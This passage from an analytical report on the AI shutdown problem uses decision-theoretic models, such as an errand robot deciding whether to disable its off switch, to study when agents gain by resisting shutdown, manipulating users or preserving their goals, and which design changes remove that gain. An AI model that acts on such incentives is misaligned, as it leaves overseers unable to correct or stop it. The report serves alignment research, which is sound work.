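One of their experiments used no expert at all. They fixed an untrained discriminator to output 0.5 for every state and action, so the agent got the same positive reward at every step. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task includes a bonus for surviving, the agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. The reward contained no information about hopping, so the agent must have learned from the reward stopping when the episode ended.

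The same positive reward failed on tasks where speed mattered. Kostrikov and colleagues had a simulated robot arm reach for a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. Without a correction for the end of the episode, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's policy from 600 human demonstrations. A reward that could be positive or negative also failed. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the unskilled agent from the expert, so most rewards are negative and the agent often learns to end the episode early.

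To fix this, they stopped assuming that the reward is zero after an episode ends. They added the absorbing state to the recordings of both the expert and the agent, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it. The agent receives this reward at every later step, as in Turner and colleagues' convention, but the size of the reward comes from the demonstrations. With this change, the agent quickly learned the arm tasks.

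*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two problems survival bias and termination bias. It also points out that the solution, a learned reward for "the end", can hinder learning when a task can end in several ways and only some of them count as success. Kostrikov and colleagues' method marks every ending with the same indicator and sets all other information to zero, so a fall looks the same as a completed task. A single sink for every shutdown has the same weakness.

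The 2020 paper also found that a version of the method needed more experience than GAIL, whereas Kostrikov and colleagues had reported needing about a tenth as much as GAIL. The results are compatible because only the original method reused old experience. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds the practical objection that the method turns a task with a fixed end into one that never ends, and that programmers have to modify each environment to include the extra states.

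These agents had no concept of being switched off, and the endings were events in a simulation. But the experiments show that a learning algorithm can learn the value of continuing even when nobody meant to reward continuing. This supports the value claim for one way of setting up rewards. The experiments also show that a different reward for the ending can remove the effect.

### Goals that shutdown satisfies

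A designer can also make shutdown the goal, as in Conitzer's proposed failsafe. Goldstein and Robinson (2024) argue in *Shutdown-seeking AI* for building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system would be useless if it could shut down at once, so they propose blocking shutdown until it has done some work. For example, its designers could lock the shutdown button in a safe and offer to open it in exchange for completed tasks.

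They claim that this goal is easier to specify than something like human flourishing. A designer could define shutdown as computing use below a certain threshold and train the system by rewarding it for pressing a button. The goal would also act as a tripwire. If the system learned to hack, it would use that skill to open the safe and switch itself off rather than harm anyone.

Another claimed benefit is that a system cannot take further precautions once it has shut down. By contrast, a system that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure that it has, so it may go on counting them and making more. Goldstein and Robinson add that a system that is still thinking can be certain it has not yet shut down. They accept that a system seeking shutdown might first take dangerous precautions, such as disempowering people who could interfere, but they think a reasonable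 attempt at shutdown would usually be more reliable.

The best-known objection to rewarding shutdown is that the system will manipulate people into switching it off. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 10, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the assigned task takes ten steps. If the system is shut down after finishing the task, the reward is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, at the start. If it frightens its users into pressing the button in two steps, the reward is worth 10 × 0.9², or 8.1.

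Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can change these numbers, for instance by responding to bad behaviour with a slow shutdown, during which the system is almost off and too weak to cause trouble. In this example, a delay of more than eight extra steps would make the task the better choice. The reply works only if people recognise the manipulation. If they miss it, the system ends up off and its designers can try again, which makes failure less harmful, provided the system does no serious harm on the way to shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that a system with access to a bomb might kill many people in destroying itself.

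They also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems to test the development process, then giving the deployed systems other goals. This would avoid manipulation after deployment, but the deployed systems would no longer have the tripwire.

Training could also lead a system that is rewarded for pressing the button to value the press itself, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing. It might also try to shut down as many times as possible. Suppose each shutdown earns a one-time reward of 10, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the system can arrange to restart and shut down again every two steps. Repeating the cycle is worth 10/(1 − 0.81), or about 53, compared with 10 for a single permanent shutdown. If the system instead gets 1 for every step in which it is off, permanent shutdown is worth 10 and the cycle only about 5.3. Rewarding the system for being off is therefore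 safer here than rewarding it for switching off.

Goldstein and Robinson discuss several other ways the shutdown goal could go wrong. If the system regards its copies as part of itself, it may try to destroy them all. It might build helpers that do not want to shut down, although Goldstein and Robinson expect it to share its designers' interest in making safe helpers. It might also resist an attempt to remove its shutdown goal, because losing that goal would make it less likely to shut down. They do not claim to solve the problem of a system that behaves well during testing because it knows it is being tested.

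### Rewards for steps towards shutdown

A poorly learned reward function can give an agent a reason to stay on even if people want it to shut down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how this could happen. If shutdown is the aim, steps towards it are useful, and a reward function learned from human judgements may reward those steps too. The agent can then collect more reward by staying close to shutdown indefinitely than by shutting down. Operation is not a bottleneck here, because the function directly rewards a condition the agent can be in only while it is on.

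Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.2 for every step it stands beside its off switch, and γ = 0.9. If it never presses the switch, its discounted total is 2. If it presses the switch now and shutdown gives a reward of 1 once, the total is 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1, so the robot does better by never pressing it. But if shutdown gives a reward of 1 in every later step, the total for pressing is 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make this kind of error dangerous: the agent cannot often visit the states with high reward, and it can often visit promising states with low reward. A shutdown state that gives its reward only once meets the first condition, but one that gives it forever does not, because the agent visits it in every later step.

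Marklund and colleagues' main example, which is not about shutdown, has three states: an ordinary state with reward 0, an intermediate state with reward −1, and the real goal, with a large reward, M. From the ordinary state, an attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability, ε. The agent can stay in the intermediate state, but after reaching the goal it has to return to the ordinary state. In the paper's extended version, they calculate the best possible average reward per step as ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), which is about 0.97 when M = 100 and ε = 0.01.

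Suppose the learned reward function gives 5 for the intermediate state instead of −1. An agent that stays there gets 5 per step under the learned reward, compared with about 1.03 for repeatedly pursuing the goal. Under the true reward, it loses 1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example, mixing even a little of a state's future value into its reward leads to this outcome if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

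Such mixing can come from a common way of learning rewards, in which people compare short clips of behaviour. The method assumes that they judge only what happens in each clip, but they may also favour a clip because it ends in a promising state. If they do, and each clip covers a single move, the method can learn how promising each state is instead of its reward.

There is some evidence of this from video games. In an earlier study, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward function learned from human feedback. To complete the level, the agent had to climb a ladder and get a key, after which the game ended and gave no more reward. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

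The shutdown case is hypothetical. Marklund and colleagues give no separate model or experiment for it, and their theorem about slight mixing applies only to the three-state example. They also expect their definition of mixing to be too strict for most real reward functions. Designers can avoid the failure in the robot example by rewarding movement towards the switch and penalizing movement away from it by the same amount, so that standing beside it earns no reward.

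## Compare the time to finish the goal with the time to shutdown

The reward after shutdown determines whether an agent does better by staying on. How much the agent should give up to stay on also depends on how much work is left and how soon someone might switch it off. We can calculate this exactly for the errand robot, which has n working steps left and a probability q of being shut down in each step. As before, the robot earns a reward of 1 for finishing and nothing if it is shut down first.

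### When disabling the switch pays

If the robot goes straight to work, it has to get through n risky steps, and its reward arrives n steps from now. The errand is then worth γⁿ(1 − q)ⁿ. If it disables the switch first, it has to get through only one risky step, but the reward arrives one step later, so the errand is worth γⁿ⁺¹(1 − q). Dividing both values by γⁿ(1 − q) shows that disabling the switch pays exactly when

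γ > (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

The left side is the share of the reward that remains after one extra step of delay. The right side is the robot's chance of surviving the n − 1 steps of risk that disabling the switch would remove. With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.1, the values are as follows:

| Working steps left | Work at once | Disable first | Gain from disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
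| 5 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

A robot with one step left never gains by disabling its switch, however high the risk of shutdown. It has to get through one step at that risk either way, so disabling the switch only delays the reward. The prevention claim therefore fails, although the value claim still holds because being on is worth 0.89 and being off is worth 0.

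With five steps left, the robot gains from disabling the switch if the added expected penalty is below about 0.29. This threshold quantifies Zador's point about retaliation. If people catch half of all attempts to tamper with the switch, the penalty must be above about 0.57 to deter the robot. That is more than half the reward for the errand.

Comparing the length of the errand with the average time to shutdown isn't enough to tell whether a robot gains by disabling its switch. At a risk of 10 per cent a step, shutdown comes after ten steps on average, yet a robot with a two-step errand already gains. Disabling the switch cuts its risk of shutdown from 19 to 10 per cent, while the delay reduces the value of the reward by only 1 per cent. The gain peaks for errands of about 24 steps and then falls, because a very distant reward is worth little even to a robot that is certain to survive.

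Russell's "however small" is true of the shutdown risk in the errand model only if γ = 1 and at least two steps remain. At γ = 0.99, a robot with a five-step errand leaves the switch alone if the risk is below about 0.25 per cent per step. At a risk of 0.1 per cent per step, the robot does better by disabling the switch only if the errand takes at least twelve steps.

The gain from disabling the switch also changes as the robot works. If the risk is 10 per cent a step and the errand is longer than about 24 steps, the gain grows at first because the reward gets closer, then shrinks because fewer risky steps remain. But if the risk is constant, a robot that has a reason to disable its switch should do so at the start, because waiting only adds risky steps. A robot that leaves the switch alone at the start has no reason to disable it later, though a sudden rise in the risk could give it one.

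The result is different if the robot knows when shutdown will come. Suppose the owner switches off every robot after exactly ten steps. A robot with a ten-step errand gets 0.904 by working and 0.895 by disabling the switch first, so it does the errand. A robot with an eleven-step errand gets nothing by working and 0.886 by disabling the switch first. Delaying the shutdown by one step would remove the second robot's reason to disable the switch.

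### Goals achieved once and goals that need maintaining

The robot gets a single reward for delivering the coffee, so when it knows it has done so, it has no further reason to stay on, as LeCun pointed out. It also has no reason to shut down, unless staying on reduces its reward.

Now suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step in which coffee is on the table. In each step there is a 2 per cent chance that someone knocks over the cup. If the robot is on, it can replace the coffee immediately, but if it is off, nobody replaces it. With γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to stay on gets a discounted total of 100. If it is off from the moment the coffee arrives, its expected discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.98), or about 34.

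If the robot has a working switch and a 10 per cent risk of shutdown in each step, standing guard is worth about 40. Disabling the switch first raises this to about 93, assuming the robot can still replace a spilled cup while it works on the switch. The gain is the same after a thousand steps as after one, because each step brings another chance of a spill and the robot never finishes guarding the cup.

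Continued operation is not strictly a bottleneck for this goal, because the cup might stay upright without the robot. The robot has a reason to stay on because something might go wrong that it could fix. If nobody ever touches the cup, the robot gets 100 whether or not it stays on. A designer can therefore weaken the incentive without changing the reward function by making the result more durable, for example with a heavier cup. Handing the job to a replacement would also weaken the incentive, but this requires adding the replacement to the model.

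### Doubt about whether the goal is complete

The claim that a robot has no reason to stay on after finishing its task assumes that it knows it has finished. Bostrom replies that an agent can never be quite certain of success, so it may go on checking. A robot told to deliver one cup of coffee could check whether it went to the right table, whether the cup was full, or whether its camera is working.

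The robot should check again if the probability that the delivery failed, multiplied by the probability that the check would detect the failure and by the reward it would recover, is greater than the reward lost by checking. Suppose the robot estimates a 5 per cent chance that the delivery failed. A check reduces its reward by 0.001, detects nine failures in ten, and never raises a false alarm. If the robot finds a failure, it can correct it and earn the reward of 1.

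The first check is worth 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the robot carries it out. If the delivery passes, the robot's doubt falls to about 0.5 per cent, and a second check is worth about 0.005. If it passes again, the doubt falls to about 0.05 per cent, and a third check is worth about 0.0005, too little to justify making it. The robot stops after two checks, although it still isn't certain.

A smaller penalty for checking or a larger reward makes little difference to how many checks the robot makes. If the penalty for each check is a hundredth as large, the robot makes four. If the original reward is a million instead of 1, it makes eight. Each successful check cuts the remaining doubt about tenfold, so the value of another check falls quickly. This assumes that the checks are independent. Looking again through the same broken camera would be worth nothing, because it would neither reduce the doubt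 nor find the failure.

If checking does not lower the robot's reward, though, Bostrom's conclusion follows. Any remaining doubt then gives another check some value, and a robot that has finished its errand has no other task to do instead. This is a problem for the simplest models, which usually do not penalize an agent for staying on. The penalty also has to be part of the agent's own reward. If the robot takes over every camera in the building to watch one cup, that may burden everyone else without lowering the robot's reward.

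A small penalty for each step of operation would stop the checking. The total penalty has to be smaller than the value of the work, because otherwise it can give the agent a reason to shut down before finishing. At 0.001 a step, the total penalty for a five-step errand is at most 0.005, far less than the errand's value of 0.56. A deadline can also stop the checking, because a check has no value once it is too late to correct a failure.

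Limiting the stakes also helps, because it limits what the robot will give up to keep checking, although the robot will still make checks that are free. If the most the robot can get is 1, a doubt of 0.5 per cent is worth at most 0.005. After its first check, the robot in the example would give up less than 0.004 to avoid shutdown. Doubt about success can therefore support the value claim even when the robot would give up almost nothing to prevent shutdown. A goal such as making as many cups of coffee as possible does not limit the stakes.

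### Thornley's first shutdown theorem

The errand robot maximises a discounted sum of rewards, but the link between preferring to stay on and preventing shutdown does not depend on this. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves the link for a wider class of agents, using only assumptions about their preferences. His model has no reward function because it describes an agent after training.

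The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice changes only the probability of a press. In particular, tampering uses up no time or resources and does not affect what happens afterwards, given that the button is or isn't pressed. The theorem has six conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else it could choose. |
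| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what will follow each action, at least one step ahead, and uses those predictions to choose. |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent does not care whether it tampered with the button, if everything else is the same. |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between two equally good prospects makes no difference to the agent. |
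| Transitivity | If the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z. |
| Better Chances | The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y. |

The agent will reliably try to prevent or cause a button press, depending on whether it prefers what happens without a press or after one.

The proof can be illustrated with the earlier example, in which the chance of a button press is 30 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone and 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press. The agent does not care about tampering in itself, so whether it tampers does not affect how good or bad it finds shutdown or staying on. Tampering therefore matters to the agent only because it moves 20 percentage points of probability from shutdown to staying on. If the agent prefers staying on, Better Chances implies that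 it prefers tampering to leaving the button alone.

In this report's terms, the theorem assumes the value claim and derives the prevention claim for cases where preventing shutdown has no drawback for the agent. The robot with one working step left prefers to stay on but leaves its switch alone because disabling the switch would delay its reward, so its behavior doesn't contradict the theorem.

The theorem does not show how many agents prefer to stay on. Thornley addresses this with a second result, which also assumes that the agent can rank any two prospects or find them exactly equal. In his example, an agent discovers facts during either a short or a long run, with zero to five discoveries in each. If it always prefers more discoveries to fewer in runs of the same length, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 comparisons between a short run and a long one. In the other 30 or more,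 it prefers one run to the other and so, in the setting of the first theorem, has a reason to influence the button. It may prefer the shorter run in some of these comparisons.

A designer could try to avoid the theorem by training an agent to dislike tampering, which would break the third condition. Thornley doubts this would be reliable. An agent trained not to block a button might learn to avoid only that method, and later distract people, make threats or build a decoy button. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak. In the errand model, a penalty of 0.3 deters the robot from disabling the switch when five steps remain and the reward is 1. If the robot later gets an errand with a reward of 10, disabling the switch gains it 2.9, so the same penalty is too small.

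### What a request to shut down tells the agent

In Thornley's model, the agent decides what to do about the button without hearing from anyone. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this leaves out something important, because a request may change an agent's preferences. His dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to.

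Thorstad adds an earlier step to the model, in which a human can ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that continuing could be dangerous. Suppose an agent thinks staying on has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 4 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth −100, while shutdown is worth 0. Staying on is then worth about 3 on average. If the request raises the probability of the bad outcome to 10 per cent, staying on is worth −6.4 on average, and the agent prefers to shut down.

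This is compatible with Thornley's theorem, which predicts that an agent whose preference has changed in this way will try to cause a press instead of preventing one. Thorstad argues that we cannot use what an agent preferred before a request to infer how it will respond.

A request also makes shutdown more likely, however, and for some agents only this effect matters. The errand robot earns its reward for delivering coffee, whatever its owner wants, so it learns nothing new about the value of coffee from a request. If a request raises its risk of shutdown from 10 to 50 per cent a step when five steps remain, its gain from disabling the switch rises from 0.29 to 0.44, and it becomes more likely to resist.

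Thorstad also argues that an agent might care about obeying. It could be indifferent to tampering when nobody has asked it to shut down, but prefer not to tamper after a request. Such an agent violates Thornley's third condition, so the theorem does not apply to it. Thorstad accepts that his argument would fail for agents that are badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, but he thinks anyone who expects such agents needs to defend that assumption. He gives the example of his dog, which is not perfectly obedient but will not eat him. Similarly, the difficulty of building an agent that always does what people want does not imply that an agent will ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

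That is a good objection to Thorstad's main target, the use of the theorem alone as evidence of catastrophic risk. It is a weaker reason to expect agents to accept shutdown. Neither the theorem nor the dog example shows whether training will produce agents that care about human preferences.

### The off-switch game and unreliable signals

The off-switch game specifies precisely when an agent should treat a press of its off switch as information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to wait as the expected value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative.

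In the earlier example, acting at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 7, because a rational human who knows the plan's value prevents an expected loss of 3. If the human instead presses the switch at random 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so acting is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to a lightning strike, and every shutdown in the errand model is random in this way.

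Real people fall between these extremes. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability ε, regardless of the plan's value. Let L be the expected loss that a perfect human would prevent by rejecting bad plans, and G the expected gain from the good plans she would approve. If the robot would otherwise act, waiting changes its expected reward by L(1 − ε) − Gε, so it should wait if ε is below L/(L + G). With L = 3 and G = 7, it should wait for any human who is wrong less than 30 per cent of the time.

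The limit can be much lower. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that can book a hotel for its user. By the assistant's estimate, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking a perfectly reliable user is worth slightly more, 40.5, because she rejects the one booking in ten that she would dislike, and those bookings are worth −5 to her on average. Here L = 0.5 and G = 40.5, so the assistant should not defer if more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading, whether because she misspeaks, lies or is wrong about what she wants.

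The advantage of asking is so small that a short delay can also eliminate it. If γ = 0.99 and the user's answers are reliable, waiting one step for a reply reduces the value of asking from 40.5 to about 40.1, which is still better than booking at once. If the reply takes two steps, the value falls to 39.7, and booking at once is better.

The 1.2 per cent limit depends on the user being as likely to make a mistake about a wonderful hotel as about a mediocre one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Applied to the hotel, that model allows the user to be wrong about 8 per cent of the time overall before the assistant should stop deferring. Deference is still not guaranteed, because a more confident assistant should defer only to a more accurate user.

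Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. Suppose 2 per cent of the user's answers are misleading and she rejects the hotel. The assistant should then be about 84 per cent sure that she dislikes it. But a hotel she dislikes is worth −5 to her on average, while one she likes is worth 45, so booking is still worth about 2.8. If the assistant can ask and then choose for itself, it will learn from her answer but still book the hotel.

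An agent may not even want the information it would get by deferring. The claim that free information never makes an agent worse off on average applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. Neth points out that agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes avoid information because it could mislead them. Perfect updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a capable agent may expect to make mistakes. These are reasons to doubt that agents are guaranteed to defer, but they don't show how often agents would refuse.

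*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that the human knows what the robot's plan is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* drops this assumption and finds that, in optimal play, an agent sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human it assists is perfectly rational. For example, a robot may have seen a test result showing that a repair is safe. If the human has not seen it and would stop the repair, the robot can serve her better by going ahead, provided it has read the result correctly.

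Designers could make a robot more willing to wait by making it less certain of what people want. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful, because it can no longer pick out good plans. They also note that, in their game, the robot can learn about the plan only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn about the plan that way, and decide for itself.

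Neth sees a deeper problem in the robot's initial beliefs. The off-switch game was meant to make a robot safe without anyone having to write down human preferences correctly. If people sometimes send misleading signals, the robot's safety depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, and getting these beliefs right may be as hard as writing the preferences down. In an example Neth takes from Russell, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot starts out confident enough that people would accept this, and doubts that their answers are reliable, it will carry out the plan without asking.

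## Check whether a successor can reach the goal

In the example so far, the errand robot works alone, so switching it off ends the errand. In practice, there may be a second robot in the cupboard, a newer model on the way, or an owner who can walk to the kitchen. Any of these could be a successor that pursues the goal after the robot stops.

Some versions of the self-preservation argument depend on a condition that a successor can make false. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) discusses an imagined system that always does whatever it predicts will lead to the most paperclips. The system has a strong incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips without it. That condition fails if an equally good paperclip maker is ready to replace it.

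*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that if a goal requires some period of continued operation, shutdown before that period ends lowers the agent's success "by entailment". This is true if the agent itself has to keep operating, but a robot's goal of getting coffee to the table can be met without that robot. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) relies on the value claim instead, and lists takeover by another system as a reason continuing might not be useful.

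### Adding a successor to the map

If we add a second robot, each state has to record whether each robot is on or off. Suppose we delete every later state in which the first robot is on. The second robot can still bring the coffee, so the first robot's operation is not a bottleneck. If we delete every state in which either robot is on, no path to the coffee remains. The bottleneck is therefore the continued operation of at least one process that pursues the goal.

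The map also needs a move that starts the successor. If only the first robot can switch on the second, the first must stay on until it does, much as it had to stay on until it started the kettle.

The successor affects the first robot's choices only if the off states give reward for coffee that someone else delivers. They can't do this if the model represents being off as a single sink state with zero reward.

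Successors differ in why they might finish the errand and why they might not:

| Successor | Why it might finish | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | It has the same skills and usually the same goal | It has the same faults, and one shutdown may stop both |
| A replacement model | It may be more capable | Its designers may have given it a different goal |
| A delegated agent, such as a program the robot wrote | The robot chose its task | It may handle only part of the work |
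| A person | The robot's off switch does not affect her | She may not want the coffee |

The relevant number is the successor's chance of finishing *given that someone has switched the robot off*. For example, if half of all shutdowns happen because the owner no longer wants coffee, she finishes the errand after at most half of them, even if she is always willing to fetch her own coffee when she wants some.

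### How good the successor has to be

Suppose a successor takes over at once when someone switches the robot off, so that no work is lost. Nobody can switch off the successor, and it finishes with probability σ. The robot gets its reward of 1 when the coffee arrives, even if the successor brings it. As before, n is the number of working steps left and q is the risk of shutdown in each step.

If the robot goes straight to work, any coffee arrives n steps from now. The robot finishes by itself with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and otherwise the successor takes over, so the errand is worth

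γⁿ[(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)σ]

If the robot disables the switch first, the coffee arrives one step later, and the successor is needed only if shutdown comes during that first step. The errand is then worth

γⁿ⁺¹[(1 − q) + qσ]

Setting the two equal shows that disabling the switch stops paying when σ reaches

(γ(1 − q) − (1 − q)ⁿ) / (1 − γq − (1 − q)ⁿ)

With γ = 0.99, q = 0.1 and n = 5, the threshold is 0.97, so a successor that finishes 95% of errands is not reliable enough for the robot to leave its switch alone. If the successor also had to repeat the interrupted step, the threshold would be 0.98.

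The threshold is so high because disabling the switch delays the robot by only one step, which reduces the reward by 1 per cent. Disabling it also lowers the chance that the errand falls to the successor from 41 to 10 per cent. About 31 percentage points of probability therefore move from a successor that might fail to a robot that cannot fail once its switch is disabled. Disabling the switch is worthwhile if 0.31 × (1 − σ) is more than 0.01, which is true for any successor that fails more than about 3 per cent of the time.

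Even so, a successor well below the threshold removes most of the gain. With no successor, disabling the switch gains the robot 0.29. With a successor that finishes nine errands in ten, it gains only 0.02. If people catch half of all attempts to tamper with the switch, a penalty of just over 0.04 is now enough to deter the robot, compared with about 0.57 when it worked alone. An added penalty also lowers the threshold quickly:

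| Expected penalty for disabling the switch | Disabling stops paying when σ reaches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.29 |
| 0.29 | 0 (it never pays) |

Extra time has a similar effect. If disabling the switch takes three steps instead of one, each with the same risk, the threshold is 0.81. If it takes five steps, the robot does better by starting work, even if it has no successor.

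These figures assume that a robot left alone always succeeds. If it finishes only 80 per cent of the errands it is left alone to do, the threshold falls in proportion, to about 0.77. If the successor finishes more than 80 per cent, the value claim reverses, because the coffee is more likely to arrive if the robot shuts down at once.

Even a successor that succeeds once in a hundred attempts therefore refutes the reachability claim, because the coffee can arrive without the robot. But the prevention claim still holds unless the successor is nearly as good as the robot or tampering has serious drawbacks.

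### Agents that do not value their own survival

Bostrom allows for much of this in his 2012 paper, though he argues that even agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would often value it as a means. He suggests that keeping a goal is in a sense more fundamental than surviving. Survival seems more basic to people because it is usually one of their final goals. Software can switch bodies or copy itself exactly, so it may have little reason to preserve any particular body or copy.

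Bostrom adds that it may sometimes make more sense to identify such systems by their final goals than by their bodies, memories or personalities. A robot that is shut down while a copy keeps running would then lose little that matters to it, but it would have a strong interest in which goals the copy pursues.

### What an agent wants its future self to pursue

Whether an agent has that interest depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that, along with each ordinary action, chooses the policy or utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function gives each possible history a number from 0 to 1, and the agent adds up these numbers with a discount, as it would rewards.

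They compare three ways of valuing the future:

| Agent | Judges future events by | Expects future actions to follow | Attitude to rewriting itself | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Either its present or its future policy | Favours it | It ends up caring only about survival |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent | It damages itself by accident |
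| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | Avoids harmful changes | It resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that communicates through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic program types the command, since its future self will then rate every position as perfect. At γ = 0.99, its expected discounted total is 100, the highest possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that this kind of change is always optimal for a hedonistic agent.

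An ignorant program may or may not type the command, because it predicts the future as though its current policy will keep choosing the moves, so changing itself seems to make no difference. A realistic program predicts that its future self would stop trying to win if it typed the command. It evaluates that future with its current utility function, which rewards winning, so it leaves the function alone.

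Everitt and colleagues prove that any policy a realistic agent changes into still chooses the best actions by the original utility function. The theorem covers only events that actually occur, so the new policy may contain bad instructions for situations that never arise. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The later theorem also holds for agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

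They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because the definition requires them to predict their future behaviour correctly and judge it by their original goal. The more useful finding is that a designer could easily build one of the other two kinds of agent. They also assume that the agent knows what each modification would do.

In the hedonistic case, an incentive to survive can appear after the original goal is gone. At worst, the rewritten chess program's only aim is to stay on and keep receiving its perfect score, and it may be hard to stop. In milder cases, it is indifferent to shutdown. Everitt and colleagues leave open which will happen, but the outcome would again depend on the reward after shutdown. If the new function also gives 1 for every step the program is off, it loses no reward by shutting down.

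The same distinctions apply when a robot hands its errand to a separate machine. The threshold of 0.97 applies to a realistic robot, because σ is the successor's chance of delivering the coffee the robot wants now. A hedonistic robot would care how satisfied its successor will be, so it could hand over to a machine that counts an empty table as a success.

### Successors with a different goal

For a realistic agent, a successor's value depends on whether it shares the agent's goal. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that a replacement model has the robot's goal and, if it does, a 95 per cent chance that it reaches that goal. Then σ is 0.76, and disabling the switch gains the robot about 0.06. Greater skill can raise σ to at most 0.8, the chance that the replacement has the robot's goal. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* cites tests in which language models stopped resisting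 shutdown when told that a more capable system would replace them, but capability does not guarantee a shared goal.

This objection matters most in the cases that worry safety researchers. People who switch off a robot for maintenance will probably still want the same errand done afterwards, but if they switch it off because it has the wrong goal, they will try to give its replacement a better one. From the robot's point of view, σ is then close to zero, so it has about as much reason to resist as if it had no successor.

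Results on self-modification support the same conclusion. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers badly specify the original utility function and want to change it, a realistic agent will resist. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers agents that plan with their current reward function and foresee that it might change. Under the paper's assumptions, the only incentive such an agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. In one example, an agent rewarded for gathering rocks avoids its user, who could alter the function, and keeps gathering rocks.

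The incentive to keep a goal has exceptions. Bostrom says an agent might change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or drop a rarely used part of them to save storage. An agent might also try to keep its goal and fail. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) replies to Everitt and colleagues by studying imperfect agents, such as ones that sometimes choose badly or have an inaccurate model of the world. It shows that self-modification can make their performance deteriorate exponentially and can gradually misalign an agent that started out aligned.

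A long chain of successors could face a similar problem. If each handover has a 99 per cent chance of preserving the goal, the chance that the goal survives fifty handovers is about 61 per cent. An agent that expects many handovers therefore has more reason to keep operating than one that expects a single good replacement.

### When one shutdown stops every copy

Copies avoid most of the doubt about a successor's goals, but they may all depend on the same power supply, company or legal permission. If two copies run in one building and someone cuts the power, neither can take over from the other. The assumption that nobody could switch off the successor is often the least realistic part of the model.

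Suppose each copy finishes 80 per cent of the time and the copies fail independently. With two copies in reserve, the chance that at least one finishes is 0.96, just short of the threshold. With three it is 0.99, and the robot no longer gains by disabling its switch. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that whatever stops the robot stops every copy, the chance of success with three copies falls to about 0.89, and adding more copies cannot raise it above 0.9.

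The modeller should therefore ask which copies of the agent each form of shutdown would stop. Switching off one machine may leave copies running elsewhere, while withdrawing the model from service may stop them all. An agent could have a strong reason to resist withdrawal but none to resist the loss of one machine. Keeping copies in separate buildings weakens the incentive to protect any one machine, but the agent still has an incentive to protect whatever the copies share.

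### Goals that refer to the agent itself

A successor doesn't help if the goal is for *this* robot to deliver the coffee. Coffee delivered by another robot then doesn't count, so σ is effectively zero and continued operation is a bottleneck again. The same is true of a chess robot whose goal is to play the games itself, and of an agent whose only goal is its own reward, if it would receive none after shutdown.

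Even an exact copy may not share such a goal. If the robot's program contains the instruction "I deliver the coffee", the copy's program contains the same words, but "I" refers to the copy, so the two robots have different goals.

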